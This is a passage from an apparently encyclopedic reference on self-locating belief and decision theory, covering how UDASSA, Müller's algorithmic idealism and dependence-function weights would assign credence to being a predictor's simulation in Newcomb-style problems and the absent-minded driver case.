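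An experience contains many bits, so a program that simply listed them would be very long. Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a whole universe and one that finds the experience in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who published a long critique of UDASSA in 2021, compares this to describing a small region of the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape that a very short formula generates. Giving the formula and the region's position takes less space than listing every dot.

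If the original and the simulation are in the same universe, the part that generates the universe is the same for both and cancels out. Suppose the shortest locating program needs *a* bits to find the original and *b* bits to find the simulation. Then, roughly,

*w* = 1/2^(*b* − *a*).

A duplicate that is exactly as easy to find as the original gets a weight of 1, as it does under Elga's principle.

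Christiano applies the theory to his two-layer computer. Suppose it takes *b* bits to locate a computer one atom thick. In a computer two atoms thick, one program of that length points to the first layer and another points to the second. Each program contributes a weight of 1/2^*b*, so the thick computer has twice the weight of a thin one. After someone splits the thick computer, the same two programs point to the two halves and the total weight is unchanged, so Christiano never has to say when the second copy appears.

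This assumes that the shortest programs point to single layers. One of Christiano's readers suggested a program that finds the computer once and then follows it through time. A thick computer that loses a layer is about as easy to follow as before, so it would lose hardly any weight. The blogger Jacob Falkovich imagines a program that searches for the wiring pattern, which is the same however often it occurs. He concludes that splitting or merging identical computers changes very little under UDASSA, the opposite of what Christiano concludes from the same theory.

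Finney's own version, in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, multiplies the weight of a universe by the fraction of its resources that the experience takes up, without mentioning layers. The fraction follows from the length of addresses, because pointing to one place among *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits. This gives each place a weight of 1/*N*, and an experience that fills *k* places gets *k*/*N*. The same experience therefore has less weight in a larger universe, so Finney wondered why ours is so big. He guessed that intelligent life is so rare that a smaller universe with equally simple laws would probably have none.

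Since *w* is the simulation's share of resources divided by the agent's, the size of the universe doesn't affect it. This method resembles weighting by thickness, except that resources plausibly include time as well as matter. A simulation run at a tenth of the speed on the same hardware would take up ten times as much of the universe's history, so it would have ten times the weight. The predictor could then make an agent more inclined to take one box by slowing down the computer that runs the simulation.

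### Ten extra bits

Suppose the predictor's simulation is exact but takes ten more bits to locate than the agent does. Its weight is 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, just below the threshold of 0.001 for the usual sums. An agent following CDT compares $1,000,000/1,024 ≈ $977 with $1,000 and takes both boxes. The simulation reasons the same way, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the simulation had taken only nine more bits to locate, the agent would have compared $1,953 with $1,000, taken only the opaque box, and received $1,000,000.

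| Extra bits needed to locate the simulation | Weight *w* | Credence in being the simulation | Prize above which CDT favours one box (*K* = $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easier to find than the agent) | 8 | 89% | $125 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | $1,000 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% | $2,000 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3% | $32,000 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 0.2% | $512,000 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1% | $1,024,000 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.0001% | about $1 billion |

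Ten bits are just enough to pick out one house on a street of 1,024. Falkovich thinks that a simulation needs far more, because a program must translate the computer's states into those of a brain before it can extract the experience. If the translation takes a kilobyte, the simulation's weight is 1/2^8,000, and no prize could be large enough to justify one-boxing. Falkovich infers that having your brain destructively scanned and uploaded would be about as bad as dying. But nobody has written a program that extracts experience from either a brain or a simulation, and one could argue just as well that the simulation would be easier to read because computers store their data more neatly.

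The theory also gives a weight to a simulation that gets some of the agent's memories wrong. A program could find the simulated mind, correct the errors and output the agent's exact experience. In a mind of 1,000 bits, it takes about ten bits to specify which one is wrong, and a few more for the instruction to change it. One wrong bit therefore cuts the weight to less than a thousandth of what it would be without the error. The theory thus implies a discount about as steep as the one we needed when we weighted copies by their similarity to the agent, to stop the less similar copies from outweighing the exact one.

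This weighting is principled, but that doesn't make the result more useful. Identifying one wrong bit in a mind of a hundred billion bits takes about 37 bits, so a simulation that misremembers a single trivial detail gets almost no weight. Giving it even that much is also strange, since nobody in the simulation has the corrected experience.

### Identical people with unequal weights

Carlsmith imagines that God creates a million identical people called Joe and puts them in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Ordinarily, each Joe would think he was equally likely to be in any of the rooms. But suppose the shortest program finds a Joe by his room number. Carlsmith's machine takes its input from a three-sided coin, whose third side marks the end of the program, so each extra binary digit divides a Joe's weight by three. The number 1 has one binary digit and the number 10 has four (1010), so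 each Joe should think he is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. Room 1,000,000 needs 20 digits, so it is about a billion times less likely than room 1.

Carlsmith calls this effect "soul magnetism", as if low numbers attracted souls, and illustrates it with a bet. God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any earlier waking. By the same reasoning, you are 75% confident of being in room 1. At each waking, someone offers you a bet that wins you $30 if you are in room 1 and loses you $70 if you are in room 2. You expect to gain 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so you accept both times and lose $40 in total. If God had numbered the rooms 0 and 1, both numbers would have had one digit, and you would have refused.

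Carlsmith admits that his example is a caricature, since no defender of UDASSA thinks that room numbers settle the matter. But every way of finding people makes some easier to find than others, perhaps because they are unusually tall or standing next to a large sign. He argues that even the smallest of these differences matters, because they come in whole bits and one bit changes the odds by a factor of two or three.

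Some defenders say the weights measure how much we should care about each person, not how likely we are to be them. Carlsmith finds this no better, since it could mean giving Joe 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm. This interpretation would not help an agent facing a predictor either, because the agent cares only about the money the original will receive.

Christiano's version also has the odd consequence that a simulated person should pay a lot to move to a computer with thicker wires, though they would never notice the difference. Christiano accepts this mainly to avoid vagueness about when one copy becomes two. Carlsmith thinks this is a weak reason, because philosophers already accept vagueness about many things that matter.

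### Not knowing the shortest program

UDASSA would be hard to use even if we accepted all these results. In another of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten identical people on Heads and ninety on Tails. The ten are in rooms numbered with the first ten primes, their hats get larger from one end of the row to the other, and a singing pigeon sits on every second hat. A thirder gives Heads a probability of 1/10, and a halfer gives it 1/2. A follower of UDASSA has to know whether the shortest program finds people by primes, hats, pigeons or something else before giving Heads a probability.

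Sleeping Beauty raises the same problem. Rice's *UDASSA* points out that if the programs that locate each of her three possible wakings are equally long, she should give Heads a probability of 1/3. But a program might use one bit for the coin and, only after Tails, a second bit for the day. The Heads waking then has a weight of 1/2 and each Tails waking has a weight of 1/4, so the probability of Heads is 1/2. With a prize of $2,500, the thirder's and halfer's answers lead to different choices against the predictor that is right 75% of the time, so the agent would have to settle how programs are written before it could choose a box.

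Carlsmith suggests that we could guess at what the theory implies, as we do when we roughly estimate an expected value. If we have no idea which of the ten people is easiest to find, we might give them equal credence. But a rough estimate simplifies a full calculation, and here we have no calculation to simplify. Equal credence also comes from our ignorance of the weights, so the agent would in practice be following Elga's principle.

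He also doubts that the shortest program has two separate parts, since using the same bits to generate the world and to find someone in it might make the program shorter. And if simpler locations get more weight, it is puzzling that we are people rather than quarks, since a program could presumably find a quark more easily. Christiano wrote in 2011 that UDASSA was the only framework he would feel comfortable using to make a real decision, but Carlsmith says he barely knows what using it that way would look like.

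### Infinitely many copies

UDASSA is most useful where counting copies fails. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many originals and infinitely many simulations, and we can't get *w* by dividing one infinity by another. Equal credences don't work either, because infinitely many of them can't add up to 1, as Weatherson showed with Morgan and her infinitely many numbered duplicates.

Programs avoid this because large numbers usually take more bits to write. Suppose a program specifies Morgan's number in a code that begins with how many binary digits the number has. The code uses one bit for the number 1, three bits each for 2 and 3, five bits each for 4 to 7, and so on. The weights are 1/2 for the first Morgan, 1/8 for each of the next two, and 1/32 for each of the next four. The groups total 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and every Morgan has some chance of being the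 one who is wondering.

The same code limits how much extra copies count. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are a million Morgans or infinitely many. A thirder becomes certain that there are infinitely many. With these weights, the first million Morgans have all but about a millionth of the total, so the odds on the coin stay almost exactly even. But Morgan must also be 50% confident that she is number 1, though only the number distinguishes that Morgan from the others. Carlsmith grants that some such inequality is probably unavoidable with infinitely many people, but other theories could accept it too, without using programs.

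Some people hope the theory also gives little weight to Boltzmann brains, because they would be hard to locate among random fluctuations. Carlsmith compares them to copies of *Hamlet* lost in a library of every possible book, when there is another copy on a pedestal by the door. But a program could find you on Earth and then search for the first random fluctuation that matches you. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, your Boltzmann double has about a millionth of your weight. That is small enough to ignore in most decisions, but the instruction might be much shorter on a different machine, which would give the double more weight.

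The theory also has the advantage of not requiring a whole number of minds. Someone who adds up the weights of programs doesn't have to decide whether leaky insulation separates one computer into two, or whether there are 1.78 experiences. Carlsmith considers this a point in the theory's favour, provided that the shortest program doesn't itself have to count observers.

The theory may also be more open to correction than a fixed rule. LessWrong's *UDASSA* explains that the theory can favour itself over any other rule for self-locating belief only up to a limit, which depends only on how complicated the other rule is. Someone who started with the wrong rule could therefore learn from experience. But Carlsmith replies that anyone can get much the same benefit by dividing their credence between several rules.

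### Why Dai gave it up

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objects that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal distribution. We would need a reason to prefer one machine before treating its distribution as the true measure of how much things exist, and he says we don't know what such a reason would look like. He adds that computation is only a small part of mathematics, since mathematicians also study imaginary "oracle machines" that solve problems no program can solve. Finney also recognised the first problem and hoped that one machine would someday turn out to be the obvious choice, though he conceded that this might sound unlikely.

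By 2011, Dai had given up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory (UDT), as he told Christiano in a comment that Rice quotes. An agent that follows UDT chooses the policy with the best results over all the situations it might be in, without first working out which one it is in. If a predictor simulates it exactly, the agent compares a policy that brings $1,000,000 with one that brings $1,000 and takes one box, whether or not the simulation takes ten extra bits to find. The agent still needs probabilities for different possible worlds, so some questions about simplicity remain, but the original and the simulation are in the same world and don't need separate probabilities.

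### Being a pattern instead of a copy

The physicist Markus Müller uses much of the same mathematics but rejects the question of which copy one is. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he identifies an agent at a given moment with its "self state", an abstract pattern such as a string of bits. If an ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain both contain the pattern, the agent is the pattern that both represent, not either brain. This resembles Zuboff's view that one experience can occur in two places, though Müller's theory does not depend on consciousness.

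His second postulate is that the chance of one self state following another equals the probability that an ideal method of learning from past data would assign. In his simplest model, a self state grows by one bit at a time, and the chance of each new bit comes from Solomonoff induction, which predicts how a universal machine with random input will continue its output. If a computable process really generates the bits, these predictions almost certainly converge on the true probabilities. Müller also proves a converse, that for any computable process of complexity *K*, the agent's experiences have a chance of at least 1/2^*K* of coming to follow it. He uses this to explain why we seem to live in a world with simple laws.

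The number of copies doesn't matter here. If your memories suggest a long life on Earth, you should expect it to continue, however many Boltzmann brains or simulations share your present state. Müller also avoids Dai's objection about machines by counting a result as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. But a ten-bit difference can change from one machine to another, so his theory can't supply a weight for a particular simulation.

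An agent may not need a weight for an exact simulation. Someone who took Müller's view literally would reason like a believer in Unification and take one box whenever the prize was above $1,000. This reasoning does not apply to an approximate simulation, because it has a different self state. Agents in Müller's simplest model also cannot forget anything, a limitation he is still trying to remove.

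### Testing the weight

UDASSA fails the test of redescription, as the bet about rooms 1 and 2 showed. The choice of machine is a more serious problem, because it amounts to choosing a language. An engineer could design a universal machine with a one-bit instruction for "the predictor's computer", which would remove the ten extra bits and change the agent's choice.

This weighting also does poorly on smoothness. If only the shortest program counted, any change in the weight would be at least a factor of two. Adding up all the programs allows some smaller changes, but a small physical change can still make an experience much harder to describe, as with the single wrong memory.

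Irrelevant changes can also affect the weight. Suppose the predictor's computer is in a room with an easy address, and the predictor moves it to a random room among the 1,024 nearest. The new address takes about ten more bits, which lowers the simulation's weight. The agent may now take both boxes with a million dollars at stake, even though the simulation runs exactly as before. Standing beside a monument could also make the agent less inclined to take one box, because the original would be easier to find.

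UDASSA passes the test of agreement only if an exact simulation is as easy to find as the agent, since otherwise the simulation's weight *w* is above or below 1. If the simulation is three bits easier to find, for example, *w* is 8. With a prize of $500 and $1,000 in the transparent box, an agent using CDT then compares 8 × $500 = $4,000 with $1,000, takes one box, and gets $500 instead of $1,000.

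## Weighting a copy by how strongly the prediction depends on the agent

The payoff depends on how the prediction varies with the agent's choice, while thickness and program length describe the machine that makes the prediction. Cooper and colleagues start from that variation and ask which self-locating beliefs would lead an agent who follows CDT to the ex ante optimal policy. They build on an older result about the absent-minded driver problem.

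### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

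He therefore cannot plan to leave only at the second exit. Always exiting gives him 0 and never exiting gives him 1, but he can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his average payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*². This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and comes to an intersection. He always reaches the first one and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. If he now reconsiders the whole plan, as though a new *p* would apply here and at any later intersection, he prefers *p* = 1/3. His preferred plan has changed since he left the bar, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before.

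The conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only the present turn and assumes that he will follow the plan at any other intersection. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. He has no reason to depart from the plan, so it is ratifiable. This result depends on thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that works like halfing and gives the first intersection a credence of 2/3. Exiting is then worth 1.33 and continuing 1.67, so he would abandon the best plan.

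The agreement between thirding and the best plan is no accident. When the driver makes continuing slightly more likely everywhere, his average payoff changes by what continuing gains at each intersection, multiplied by how often he gets there. Thirding sets his credences in proportion to how often he gets there. The advantage that CDT sees in continuing is therefore the slope of the average payoff divided by the expected number of intersections:

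(4 − 6*p*) / (1 + *p*).

At the best policy, no small change raises the average payoff, so an agent using CDT has nothing to gain by changing it either. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this for every problem in which one agent decides on several occasions without knowing which occasion it is. The proof carries over to a predictor that runs exact simulations, because the original and the simulations are also occasions of this kind. In such problems, any policy that updateless decision theory would choose is also ratifiable for CDT with thirding.

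The reverse does not hold. If the payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, never exiting is best. But a driver who expects always to exit is sure that he is at the first intersection, and he thinks that if he continued now, he would exit at the next one and get 0. Always exiting is therefore ratifiable too, although it yields only half as much. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* accordingly treats CDT with thirding as an equilibrium concept, an alternative to choosing the best policy in advance.

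Piccione and Rubinstein did not commit to this solution. They saw some appeal both in treating the driver's other decisions as fixed and in having him assume that whatever he decides now he would also decide elsewhere, but they thought neither approach universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting do involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended the approach of treating other decisions as fixed to games with several players and showed that an equilibrium of this kind always exists.

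### Dependence functions

Piccione and Rubinstein's result covers only exact copies. Cooper and colleagues replace the copies with "dependants", parts of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. A dependant might be a predictor, a twin, or the agent's own body under the influence of a drug. Each has a dependence function *F*, which gives the dependant's policy for every policy the agent might have. For an exact copy, *F*(*p*) = *p*. For the predictor that is right 75% of the time,

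*F*(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*,

where *p* is the agent's chance of one-boxing and *F*(*p*) is the chance that the predictor fills the opaque box. The function records what one should expect of the dependant given the agent's policy and leaves open how the link arises.

If the agent could regard every dependant as running simulations of it, the older result would apply. Cooper and colleagues try three ways of interpreting dependants as simulators.

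The exact method requires a dependant that could have run a fixed number of simulations and acted on their choices by some rule. This is possible only if *F* is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. The function 4*p*(1 − *p*) does not qualify. It equals 1 at *p* = 1/2, so the predictor would have to be certain to fill the box. But any finite number of simulations would sometimes all take both boxes, and the predictor would then have to leave the box empty, because *F* is 0 for an agent who always takes both.

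The second method uses better and better approximations. The dependant runs many simulations, observes what share of them one-box, and acts as *F* prescribes for an agent with that chance of one-boxing. This works for any continuous *F*, meaning one without sudden jumps, and the best policies in the approximate problems converge on the best policies in the real one. But an odd choice of approximation can cause trouble, because each small ripple in an approximate function can add a ratifiable policy. Cooper and colleagues show that with enough ripples, any policy can be the limit of ratifiable ones.

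The third method uses a local simulation model, which needs to be accurate only for policies very close to the one the agent expects to follow. The agent can use a different model for a different policy. This is enough to check whether a policy is ratifiable, because the check depends only on what would happen if the agent chose differently this once. Such local models exist exactly when *F* is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every point.

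### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues test these methods on a case in which the police have caught identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her sister by staying silent, or defect by testifying against her. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects, and 0 if she alone cooperates. The police wake Theodora twice, using a drug to keep her from remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

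The twins think alike, so Dorothea's chance of cooperating, *p*, is evidence about Theodora's chance on each awakening, *F*(*p*). Dorothea's average payoff is

2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)².

In the first version of the story, Theodora is the more indecisive twin, and *F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora cooperates only five times in six. The exact method works here because Theodora behaves just as if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 did what most of the simulations did and otherwise did the opposite. There are then six simulations and one original, so Dorothea's credence in being one of Theodora's simulations is 6/7.

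Dorothea does best by cooperating with probability 0.88, which gives her an average payoff of about 2.19, compared with 2.08 if she always cooperates or always defects. At 0.88, cooperating and defecting have equal expected value under CDT. If she is a simulation, cooperating sometimes changes the majority and makes Theodora cooperate, while if she is the original, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. These effects cancel when weighted by her credences. Always cooperating is not ratifiable, because one simulation can't change the majority when the other two are sure to cooperate.

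For the same reason, always defecting is ratifiable. A third ratifiable policy is to cooperate with probability 0.36, which yields an average of about 1.68, the lowest of any policy Dorothea could adopt. The payoff curve is level there because it is at its minimum, and CDT does not distinguish a minimum from a maximum.

In the second version, Dorothea takes a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability *p*, she now cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability equal to the square root of that, so her overall probability of cooperating matches Dorothea's. Dorothea's average payoff is then 2.1 + 0.8*p*, so she should always cooperate.

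The exact method fails because a square root is not a polynomial, but the local method works. Suppose Dorothea expects always to cooperate. Near that policy, Theodora behaves as if she ran one simulation on each awakening and cooperated with probability 0.95 if the simulation cooperated and 0.53 if it defected. There are two simulations and one original, so Dorothea's credence in being part of Theodora is 2/3. In that case, cooperating gains 1.2. If she is the original, cooperating loses 1.6, since the drug lets her choice take effect only 80% of the time. The expected gain is 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 ≈ 0.27, so always cooperating is ratifiable.

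### Weights without simulations

Cooper and colleagues then do without simulations and give each dependant a weight directly. They call the method Generalised Generalised Thirding. Each dependant has a weight *ρ*, which is never negative, and a transformation *τ*, which says how the dependant would act if the agent "chose" an act from that location. For two acts, such as cooperating (C) and defecting (D), let *τ*(C) and *τ*(D) be the dependant's chances of cooperating after each choice. Whenever *ρ* is above zero, their definition amounts to two conditions:

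*ρ* × [*τ*(C) − *τ*(D)] = the slope of *F* at *p*,

*p* × *τ*(C) + (1 − *p*) × *τ*(D) = *F*(*p*).

The first condition is that the weight and the effect of the choice together match how strongly the dependant varies with the agent. The second is that the dependant behaves as expected if the agent follows its policy. The agent's credence in being a given dependant is then proportional to *ρ* times the expected number of times the dependant acts. If a predictor always does the opposite of what the agent does, the weight is still positive, and *τ* swaps the two acts.

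For the second version of the twins, the paper gives each of Theodora's awakenings a weight of 2 and the drugged Dorothea a weight of 0.8, using a *τ* that leaves her choice unchanged. Dorothea's credence in being part of Theodora is then 4/4.8 = 5/6. The local method gave 2/3, but she should cooperate under either method.

The weight of 0.8 is mistaken. If *τ* leaves the choice as it is, then *τ*(C) = 1 and *τ*(D) = 0, and the second condition becomes *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which is true only when *p* = 0.5. If Dorothea always cooperates, *τ*(C) must be 0.9. The slope is 0.8 and *τ*(D) cannot be negative, so *ρ* must be at least 8/9. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives the same minimum. A weight of 1 is allowed if *τ* includes the drug's effect, and this weight lowers the credence from 5/6 to 4/5.

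The slip makes no difference to what Dorothea should do, as the table shows for a Dorothea who expects always to cooperate.

| Weight of each awakening of Theodora | Weight of Dorothea herself | Credence in being part of Theodora | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 (the minimum) | 8/9 (the minimum) | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| 1 (local method) | 1 | 2/3 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.8 (as printed) | 5/6 | 0.17 |
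| 2 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.16 |
| 100 (a hundred simulations) | 1 | 99.5% | 0.004 |

In every row, the expected gain multiplied by the total weight of all three locations is 0.8, the slope of Dorothea's average payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, the advantage CDT assigns to an act is the slope of the average payoff in the direction of that act, divided by the total weight. A larger weight makes the agent more confident of being a dependant and reduces the effect it expects to have if it is one by the same factor. A policy is therefore ratifiable exactly when the average payoff does not slope upwards from it in the direction of any act, whichever weights the agent uses. The best policy always meets this condition if the dependence functions are differentiable.

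### One predictor and many credences

The same freedom exists in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent expects to take one box and faces the predictor that is right 75% of the time. The slope of *F* is 0.5. The second condition requires *τ*(one box) to be 0.75, the chance that a one-boxer's box is full. The first condition then gives *ρ* × [0.75 − *τ*(both boxes)] = 0.5. Since *τ*(both boxes) cannot be below 0, *ρ* can be any number from 2/3 upwards.

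| Weight *ρ* of the prediction | Chance of a full box if the prediction "takes both" | Credence in being the prediction | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0% | 40% | $299,400 |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | $249,500 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | $166,333 |
| 100 | 74.5% | 99% | $4,941 |

The expected gain is always $499,000/(1 + *ρ*), where $499,000 is the difference between the two policies' average payoffs, $750,000 and $251,000. In the decision rule from the first section, *w* is *ρ* and *d* is 0.5/*ρ*, so their product is always 0.5. CDT favours one box whenever the prize is above $2,000, which is also when one-boxing is the better policy. The two conditions also prevent the agent from discounting twice for the predictor's errors, because a lower *ρ* always comes with a larger effect.

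So the agent still takes one box, but with suitable weights its credence in being the prediction can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Even the original's weight can vary, because the original counts as an exact copy of itself, and an exact copy can have any weight of 1 or more as long as *τ* weakens the effect of its choice to match. If the original has a weight of 6 and the prediction a weight of 2/3, the agent is only 10% confident that it is the prediction. It also has to believe that if it is the original and decides to take both boxes, it will actually do so only one time in six.

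### A predictor that no weight can handle

The guarantee depends on *F* having no jumps. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example about a bottle of wine. Yesterday, a demon predicted whether the agent had a nonzero chance of drinking the wine, and poisoned it if so. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

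Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking it would gain 1. If it is the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink whether or not the demon poisons the wine. Any credence in being the real agent therefore makes drinking the better choice, so the best policy is not ratifiable.

Cooper and colleagues generalize this result using two definitions. A theory of self-locating beliefs is faithful if, whenever an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that copy and expects its choice there to make the copy more likely to act the same way. A theory is fanciful if it ever gives credence to a location that has no chance of existing. In the wine problem, no theory that is faithful and not fanciful makes the best policy ratifiable. To stop itself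 from drinking, a fanciful agent would need only 1% as much credence in facing a poisoned bottle as in facing a safe one. But the demon never poisons wine for an agent who never drinks, so the agent would be giving credence to something it knew to be impossible.

The problem would go away if the demon's chance of poisoning the wine rose continuously from zero, however steeply, with the agent's probability of drinking. The agent could then drink rarely enough to keep poison unlikely. The best policy would be to drink with some tiny probability, and that policy would be ratifiable if the rise had a definite slope everywhere.

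Allowing fanciful beliefs would not fix the method in general. Cooper and colleagues also consider a dependant that copies the agent's chance of performing an act but rounds it down, say to the nearest thousandth. This dependant is almost an exact copy, but its dependence function rises in steps. Any theory that made the best policy ratifiable in every such problem would have to treat the agent's choice as having no effect whenever the agent randomised. Every policy that randomises would then be ratifiable, so the theory would give almost no guidance.

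How much this matters for real predictors is unclear. If a predictor runs a finite number of simulations and sees only their choices, its dependence function is always smooth. For the function to jump, the predictor must be able to tell a chance of exactly zero from a chance of one in a trillion, perhaps by reading the agent's program.

Ratifiable policies that are worse than the best one are a more practical problem, since they arise even when the dependence is smooth. If Dorothea expects to cooperate with probability 0.36, she has no reason to change, however bad the result. She could pick whichever of the three ratifiable policies has the highest average payoff, but then she would be choosing a policy in advance, without using her self-locating credence. This problem doesn't arise in the simple Newcomb problem, where *F* is a straight line. The average payoff there rises or falls at a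 constant rate as one-boxing becomes more likely, so only the best policy is ratifiable, apart from exact ties.

### A belief about location or a device

Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not merely the policies themselves. Whether they succeed depends on whether *ρ* expresses a belief about where the agent is or is a number chosen so that CDT arrives at a policy already known to be best.

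Two features of the method support the first reading. First, an agent has to set its credences from the dependence functions and its policy before it knows what is in the boxes, so it can't adjust them to suit the payoffs. Second, the method allows the ordinary answer when a dependant really does run simulations. If the predictor samples three simulations, a weight of 3 is always permissible, and it gives the credences of a thirder who counts copies.

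But the method also allows many other answers. Suppose the predictor ignores the agent and tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. The slope of *F* is then 0, and the definition allows any weight, provided that *τ* gives a 50% chance of a full box whatever the agent chooses. An agent could therefore be 99.9% confident that it is the coin toss. This would do no harm, since the agent would also think that its choice made no difference if it were the coin toss, but nobody would be that confident on the evidence.

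We also can't always interpret the weight as a number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues construct a smooth dependence function for which a weight of 2 is allowed at a particular policy, but no model that runs two or fewer simulations on average reproduces the dependence there.

The most serious difficulty arises when the agent can rule out being the dependant. In the earlier example, the predictor simulated the agent's twin and was right 99% of the time. An agent who knew it was not the twin took both boxes, which was the worse policy. The dependence method corrects this, but only if the agent gives enough weight to the prediction. For an agent who expects to take one box, the slope is 0.98 and the smallest weight for the prediction is 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the original has a weight of 1, the agent must be at least 49.7% confident that it is the simulated twin, even though it remembers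 its own name and knows that the twin has a different one.

Cooper and colleagues accept this consequence. They point out that two prisoners who reason identically might wear shoes of different colours, and that CDT could miss the best policy if each prisoner gave credence only to locations that matched what she saw. They therefore leave observations out of the main theory. This is sensible for making decisions, because the colour of the shoes does not affect how the prisoners reason. But it is hard to accept as an account of belief, since someone who can see her own shoes has excellent evidence about which prisoner she is.

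We cannot find the true weight by looking at the choices it leads to, because every permissible *ρ* leads to the same choices. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes how this method applies to the dispute between halfers and thirders. We turn the Sleeping Beauty problem into a decision, work out which choice each belief leads to, and ask whether that choice is reasonable. Neal's wager on the coin toss is an example.

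*ρ* is therefore better read as a device. Multiplying it by the effect of the choice gives a real quantity, the slope of the dependence function, but the division of that quantity between credence and effect is a convention. If a predictor is known to run a simulation that the agent could be, thirding gives an independent reason to fix the credence, and *ρ* can express a belief. There is no such reason if the predictor uses only statistics or simulates somebody else. An agent who wants to one-box against such a predictor would do better to treat its policy as evidence about the prediction, as in EDT. Cooper and colleagues also mention theories on which a single decision settles both the agent's act and the prediction, so that someone who holds such a theory doesn't have to wonder whether they are the agent or the prediction.

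### The four tests applied to *ρ*

The credence that comes with *ρ* fails the test of redescription. Cooper and colleagues describe the 75% predictor in two ways. In the first, it tosses a coin and runs an exact simulation only on Tails, which gives a thirder a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation. In the second, it is described only by its dependence function, and if the original has a weight of 1, the credence of an agent who expects to one-box cannot be below 40%. The credences differ because on Tails the simulation determines the prediction, so *τ*(one box) would be 1, not the 0.75 that the second condition requires. The agent's choice passes the test because it depends only on the slope of the average payoff, which is the same on both descriptions.

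One could remove the freedom by always giving the copy the smallest permissible weight and the original a weight of 1. For an agent who expects to one-box against a predictor with accuracy *r*, the smallest weight is (2*r* − 1)/*r*, which falls gradually from 1 for a perfect predictor to 0 for one that does no better than chance, as the test of smoothness requires. In other cases the smallest weight jumps. If the chance of a full box is *p*², it is 2 for every *p* above zero and 0 when *p* is exactly zero. An agent that took one box once in a million times would be two thirds confident of being the prediction, while an agent that never did so would be certain of being the original. The effect on the prediction is tiny in the first case and absent in the second, so the value of one-boxing does not jump along with the credence.

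This method does best on insulation. Thicker wires, a different name for the simulated kindergarten teacher, and a computer in a room that is harder to find don't change the dependence function, so they don't change the smallest weight. Adding a simulation that the predictor runs and ignores doesn't change either one. Someone who set *ρ* by counting simulations would give more credence to being a simulation in that last case, but would also divide the same total effect among more simulations, and so would choose the same boxes.

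The method passes the test of agreement whenever the dependence function is differentiable, because the best policy is then always ratifiable, but it fails for the demon with the wine. Weights based on likeness, matter or program length have no comparable guarantee. The guarantee, however, covers the product of weight and effect, which an agent who knows the slope of the dependence function can calculate without deciding how likely it is to be a simulation.

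## Several simulations whose answers are combined

A single simulation can mispredict the agent's choice if the agent sometimes chooses at random or if a hardware fault corrupts the answer. A careful predictor might therefore run the agent several times and combine the answers. The agent could be in any of these runs, so each extra run makes a thirder more confident of being simulated. But with more runs, each one may have little or no effect on what the predictor puts in the boxes.

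The calculations for the majority, unanimity and lockstep cases below, and for their variations, are original to this reference. They assume exact simulations and an agent who follows CDT and thirding.

### A majority of three

Suppose the predictor runs the agent three times and fills the opaque box if at least two of the runs take one box. Each run draws its own random numbers, so the choices are independent. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the chance of a full box is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With three simulations and one original, the agent's credence in being simulated is 3/4.

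A run can change the result only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). With the usual sums, the expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

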